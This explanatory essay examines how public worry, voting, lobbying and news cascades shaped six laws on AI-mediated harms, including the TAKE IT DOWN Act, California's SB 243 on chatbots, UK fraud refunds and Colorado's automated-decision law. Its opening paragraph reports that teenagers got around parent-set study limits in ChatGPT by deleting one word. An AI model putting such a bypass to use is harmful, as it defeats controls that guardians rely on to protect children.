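However, a safeguard can fail if it is too easy to turn off. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that teenagers could get around the study hours their parents had set in ChatGPT by deleting a single word from their message. The danger is greater in fraud, because the fraudster wants the safeguard off and may be on the phone telling the victim how to do it. India's proposal would let older customers opt out of needing a trusted person's approval. A bank could keep that option and still thwart most phone fraudsters by making the change take effect a day or two later.

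## Whose concerns become law

Unless the law requires a safeguard, a company can withdraw it as easily as it introduced it. Legislators hear about problems from pollsters, voters, lobbyists, journalists and individual victims, rather than by ranking harms by how many people suffer them, as they could in principle. Each of these routes favours some groups over others.

### Public demand for action

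Most Americans want their government to do more about scams. In Gallup's survey, 82% said it was doing too little to stop scammers from reaching people, although 45% said "probably" and 37% said "definitely". The total was 87% among Democrats and 76% among Republicans. Gallup doesn't break the answer down by age or income, so it is unclear whether the people who worry most about scams are also the most likely to want the government to do more.

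Older people may well want more government action. About seven in ten Americans aged 60 and over say a suspected scammer contacts them at least once a day, compared with about four in ten of those under 30, according to an AP-NORC poll reported in Claims Journal's *Americans Are Inundated With Scams. Why Do So Few Victims Report Them?* (2026). Gallup thinks frequent contact with scammers probably influences people's views on government action.

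A legislator can't tell from a general demand for action whether to hire more investigators, make banks refund victims or make phone companies block calls. Complaints contain more detail, but 65% of adults told Gallup they wouldn't know where to report a $5,000 loss. Officials who rely on complaints therefore hear mostly from people who know where to send them.

### Votes, organisations and news

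Politicians have more reason to listen to people who vote. According to the Census Bureau, about 75% of American citizens aged 65 and over voted in the 2024 presidential election, compared with about 48% of those aged 18 to 24. Some victims can't vote in national elections, including children under 18 targeted with sexual deepfakes and the parents without Dutch nationality whom the Dutch tax authority's model marked as risky.

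People who organise can press for a particular clause in a bill, which they can't do by answering a poll. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that a few companies with a lot at stake organise more easily than millions of people who each have a little at stake. Older Americans are a partial exception because AARP already has tens of millions of members and employs lobbyists. People who have lost $500 to fake job offers have no comparable organisation.

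News coverage can make one case more influential than votes or lobbying. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how alarm about a danger can grow through an "availability cascade", in which people who voice a belief make it more prominent, which makes it seem more plausible to others, who then repeat it. Some people join in because they assume the others know something, and some because they fear looking callous if they disagree. Kuran and Sunstein call activists who try to start a cascade "availability entrepreneurs".

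A small difference between two communities can decide whether a cascade happens. In an example adapted from the sociologist Mark Granovetter, one of 100 residents will complain about a danger unprompted, a second will complain once one other person has, a third once two others have, and so on, until all 100 have complained. In an otherwise identical community, the second resident waits for two others, so the first complains alone. The two communities are almost equally worried, but a politician would see a mass movement in the first and only one person complaining in the second.

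Kuran and Sunstein's best-known example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, beside an old chemical dump. Residents' protests in 1978 became national news, and two years later Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up toxic waste sites. Kuran and Sunstein thought the alarm went far beyond the evidence of harm. To limit such reactions, they proposed giving civil servants more protection from mass demands and creating a public database of scientific evidence about risks.

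They accept that cascades sometimes do good, for example by drawing attention to a neglected danger, so a law produced by a cascade isn't necessarily mistaken. The theory is also hard to test, because almost any popular law can look like the result of a cascade afterwards, while campaigns that never caught on leave little trace.

### Whose preferences policy follows

Even when a concern is widespread, the government may respond more to some people than to others. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page took 1,779 survey questions about proposed policies from 1981 to 2002 and compared the answers with what the US government did in the four years after each was asked. They estimated the views of people in the middle and near the top of the income distribution, and recorded the positions of 43 major interest groups.

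Middle-income people's opinions had almost no effect on policy independent of the views of affluent people and interest groups. The government adopted about 45% of policy changes that four in five affluent people supported, but only 18% of those that one in five supported. Business groups had more influence than mass-membership groups. AARP and the labour unions were among the few groups that tended to want the same policies as average citizens.

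Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) objected in *When Do the Rich Win?* that middle-income and affluent majorities agreed on about 90% of the same questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. By this count, middle-income people got the outcome they wanted about as often as the rich did. Gilens and Page reply that people who get what they want only because richer people want it too have no real power.

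The original study and the objection to it can both be right, because the study is about who causes policy outcomes and the objection is about how often people get the outcomes they prefer. Neither compares victims with non-victims, and pollsters rarely ask about the details of a bill. Rich and poor Americans hold similar views of how harmful scams are, so differences in income are unlikely to decide whether Congress acts on them, though they may matter more when it decides who pays.

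### Six laws compared

The table describes six laws and sets of rules that bear on AI-mediated harm. Its second column covers the worry people expressed in polls or campaigns, which may differ from what they felt in private.

| Law or rules | Who visibly worried | Who suffers the harm | Who lobbied | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly FTC report on older consumers (US) | Older adults | All ages about equally often; over-60s lose most money | Groups for older people | Over-60s, indirectly |
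| TAKE IT DOWN Act (US) | Women and parents | Both sexes; women probably suffer more | Victims' families and platforms for; free-speech groups against | Anyone who finds an image and asks for its removal |
| SB 243 on chatbots (California) | Parents | Unknown; reported cases include adults | Bereaved parents, child-safety groups, technology companies | Children most, all users in part |
| Fraud reimbursement rules (UK) | No clear group | Bank customers of all ages | Consumer groups for; payment firms for a lower limit | Anyone tricked into a covered transfer |
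| Scams Prevention Framework (Australia) | Over-35s, for most AI-enabled crime | Young adults and high earners more often | Consumer groups for refunds; banks against | Customers of covered firms |
| SB 26-189 on automated decisions (Colorado) | No clear group | Unknown | Technology, business, labour and consumer groups | People who receive an unfavourable decision |

### Fraud against older people

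The Elder Abuse Prevention and Prosecution Act of 2017 requires the FTC's chair to send Congress a yearly list of enforcement actions that involved at least one victim aged 60 or over. Nearly every consumer case involves such a victim, so the list even includes cases about children's privacy. The FTC adds a detailed analysis of older people's complaints. It also works with AARP and others under the Stop Senior Scams Act.

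Poorer and younger victims of fraud do not appear to have an equivalent in federal law. The FTC's complaint form asks for a person's age but not their income or race. For *Serving Communities of Color*, a 2021 staff report, the agency had to infer race from the make-up of the neighbourhoods complaints came from. The report wasn't part of any yearly series Congress requires.

The difference affects later debates. A legislator worried about older victims can cite years of official figures, while one worried about households on $30,000 a year must look for a survey. Congress's interest in older people thus helps produce the evidence for paying them more attention. The original choice was still defensible, because older people lose the most money, and convenient, because another federal law already defined an elder as someone aged 60 or over.

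The report itself does not require any bank or website to protect older people. Enforcement does more to protect them, and it usually helps people of all ages. In 2025 Walmart paid $10 million to settle FTC claims that it had let fraudsters use its money transfer service, and agreed to take action to prevent such transfers. The FTC lists the case as one with a significant impact on older adults, but younger customers get the same protection.

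### Sexual deepfakes

The TAKE IT DOWN Act grew out of the cases of a few girls whose families spoke publicly. In 2023 a classmate made fake nudes of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Aledo, Texas, and shared them on Snapchat. Her mother spent months trying to get them removed, and succeeded only after Senator Ted Cruz's office intervened. Cruz unveiled the bill in June 2024 (ABA Journal, *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*). Melania Trump campaigned for it, the House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it in May 2025.

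The campaign had several features of a cascade, including vivid victims, a prominent sponsor and a cause that few politicians would want to oppose. But surveys show the danger was real and many teenagers had experienced it. The law also covers men and boys, although the best-known cases involved girls.

The Act makes it a crime to publish sexual images of someone without their consent, whether the images are real or fake. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images, and known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC (2026) opened a website that day for complaints about platforms that fail to do so. It had already written to 15 large companies, including Meta, Snapchat and X.

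The same month, the FTC (2026) warned 12 "nudifying" services that they faced penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The warnings were apparently for failing to offer a way to request removal, not for producing fake nudes. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explained how victims could report platforms that missed the deadline.

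The removal rule helps only people who know that an image exists and where it is. Criminal investigators can pursue some other cases because they don't need to wait for a removal request. In June 2026 the Justice Department seized websites that carried deepfakes of well-known women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). But deepfakes of celebrities on a public website are much easier to find than images shared in a private group chat at a school.

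Large technology companies including Meta supported the Act, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that the deadline would push platforms to delete lawful material. Bans on the tools themselves meet more resistance from industry. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in July 2026 to block a Minnesota law against "nudification" technology. Masnick (2026), who has no sympathy for the company or for such apps, argues that the law is far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. A company with money at stake can therefore also have a good legal objection.

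### Children and chatbots

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, also grew out of individual cases. Megan Garcia, the mother of Sewell Setzer, testified for the bill at several hearings, according to *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. In August, after learning of Adam Raine's death, Padilla wrote to every member of the state legislature to stress the need for safeguards. The bill passed by 33 votes to 3 in one chamber and 59 to 1 in the other.

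The law requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts in both adults and children, including referring users to crisis services. Companies must also remind children that they are talking to a machine and keep sexual content from them. People harmed by a violation can sue.

Lobbying changed SB 243 before it passed. LAist's *New California law forces chatbots to protect kids’ mental health* reports that the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, first opposed the bill but supported it after amendments. Two groups that had backed it, Common Sense Media and Tech Oversight, thought the amendments conceded too much. They shifted their support to another bill, AB 1064, which would have kept chatbots from children unless companies could show the products were not foreseeably capable of harming them. Governor Gavin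 Newsom vetoed AB 1064.

The parents' stories put chatbots on the agenda but did not determine how strict the law would be. Newsom vetoed AB 1064, arguing that it might keep children from using chatbots at all, so the veto doesn't prove that companies got their way. Neither side could easily show that its bill was proportionate, because no reliable figures exist on how many children chatbots harm or help.

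California went further in September 2026, when Newsom signed laws that include limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The laws also penalise technology companies for harm to children, and Adam Raine's mother held his photograph at an event for them (Associated Press, 2026, *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media*).

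SB 243 may eventually produce some of the missing evidence, because it requires companies to report each year how often they refer users to crisis services. But these counts won't measure harm directly. A company that got better at detecting suicidal thoughts would report more referrals even if fewer of its users were in danger.

### Fraud at any age

Britain bases its rules on the payment rather than on who made it. Since October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to refund most customers tricked by fraudsters into sending money to another British account, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally, so both have a reason to stop the payment. A firm can refuse to refund a customer who was grossly negligent, unless a vulnerability affected the customer's ability to protect themselves.

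This ties protection to harm unusually closely. A student with a small loss and a pensioner with a large one have the same right to a refund, although a firm can deduct up to £100 from a claim. Victims don't need to know whether the fraudster used AI, or to have worried enough about fraud to protect themselves.

The rules don't cover international payments, or transfers that customers make to their own accounts at a cryptocurrency exchange before paying the fraudster from there. In the United States, almost three-quarters of AI-tagged losses are in complaints that mention cryptocurrency. If the pattern is similar in Britain, many of the largest losses may fall outside the rules.

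The consumer group Which? started the campaign in 2016 with a formal complaint to the regulator. Payment firms later objected to the planned limit of £415,000 per claim, and the regulator cut it to £85,000 shortly before the rules began, saying the lower limit would still cover more than 99% of claims. The cut affects few victims but a larger share of the money, and it probably affects older people most. Kuran and Sunstein recommend protecting officials from public pressure, but this does not protect them from industry pressure.

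Under Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in 2025, the government can require banks, phone companies and digital platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, or face fines of up to about A$50 million. Including platforms makes sense because a bank sees only the final payment, not the fake advertisement that led to it. But victims do not get an automatic refund. They must show that a firm failed in its duties, which is harder for people who lack time, good English or confidence. Consumer groups had wanted a version of the British system, but the banks opposed it.

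American law requires banks to refund many electronic payments made by a thief, but generally not those that customers are tricked into making themselves. In September 2026 the FTC asked for public comments on changing its rule against impersonation to address platforms' role in scams, Newsroom America reports. Such a rule could help younger people who meet fraudsters through social media advertisements as much as it would help older people.

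### Automated decisions

People harmed by automated decisions are poorly placed to campaign, because many don't know that an automated decision harmed them. Colorado nevertheless passed a broad law in 2024 covering AI used in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. It never took effect, and in May 2026 the legislature replaced it with SB 26-189, a narrower law that starts on 1 January 2027.

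The new duties, summarised in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), require organisations to tell people when they use software that materially influences such a decision. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to explain the software's role in plain language. That person can then correct factual errors in their data and ask for a human to reconsider it.

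These notices could let people challenge a harm they would otherwise not have noticed, but won't show them whether the decision was unfair. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), people can correct facts but not scores or predictions. A right to correct their data wouldn't have helped the older applicants rejected by iTutorGroup's software, because their birth dates were accurate. A human reviewer might have helped them, but a single applicant still couldn't have seen that the software had rejected everyone else of the same age.

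The 2024 law would have done more to expose such patterns. It required organisations to assess their systems' impact, run programmes to manage risk and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The new law drops all of these requirements, as EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) points out. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 must usually give organisations 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. Organisations must keep records for at least three years, so an investigator could still compare many people's cases, but would need a reason to start an investigation.

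The law's reach also depends on what "materially influences" means. *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026) reports that the attorney general's draft rules of August 2026 offered a low and a high threshold for comment. Under a high threshold, an employer might avoid the law by treating a software score as a minor factor. California's rules, which start on the same day, are narrower. Zweifel-Keegan explains that they apply only when software substantially replaces human judgement and that, unlike Colorado's, they don't cover public benefits. A system like the Dutch one would therefore be more likely to fall under Colorado's law than under California's rules.

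Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both Colorado laws, blamed the weaker version on "massive amounts of money" from technology companies, according to Colorado Newsline's *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026). The governor's working group, whose meetings were not fully public, had negotiated most of the text. But consumer and labour representatives also supported the compromise. A coalition that included the AFL-CIO labour federation called it a good first step, The Colorado Sun (2026) reports. Javier Mabrey, a legislator, voted for the bill but called it far too weak. He wanted people to be able to sue and complained that consumers don't know how these "black boxes" work.

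The federal government also put pressure on Colorado. After xAI sued over the 2024 law in April 2026, the Justice Department moved to join the case. Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI while the case was on hold. The Gazette (2026) reports that, under the agreement, xAI will seek a court order within 28 days after the state finishes its rules, including any rules for a replacement law. EPIC thinks the new law may remove the basis for some or all of xAI's claims, because it drops many of the provisions the company objected to.

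### Cost and industry opposition

In these cases, worry often helped get a bill introduced, but the cost to organised companies seems to have had more effect on what the final law required. A yearly report on older victims costs banks and platforms nothing. The TAKE IT DOWN Act required large platforms to extend removal systems that most already had. A trade group supported SB 243 after it was amended. Colorado's law was much more demanding, and it lost its main requirements.

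Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act* quotes Rodriguez's account of an earlier attempt at a compromise, in August 2025. He said that businesses, consumer advocates, labour and educators had reached agreement, but large technology companies opposed the bill because it made them liable for harm. As the bill's sponsor, Rodriguez had a reason to blame powerful opponents, and some of the objections may have been sound. Impact assessments cost money, and a small employer may know little about the software it buys.

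Britain's reimbursement rules impose large costs on banks, which is evidence that industry opposition isn't always decisive. But the conditions there were unusual. The losses were easy to count, the consumer group Which? had pressed the issue for years, and many large banks had already signed a voluntary refund code in 2019. Banks already paying refunds had a reason to want their competitors to do the same. Victims of hidden discrimination have none of these advantages.

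Looking only at laws that passed also leaves out harms that never led to one. None of the six laws helps young adults who can't find a first job because of AI. They can vote and may be very worried, but they have no company to complain about and no particular decision to challenge.
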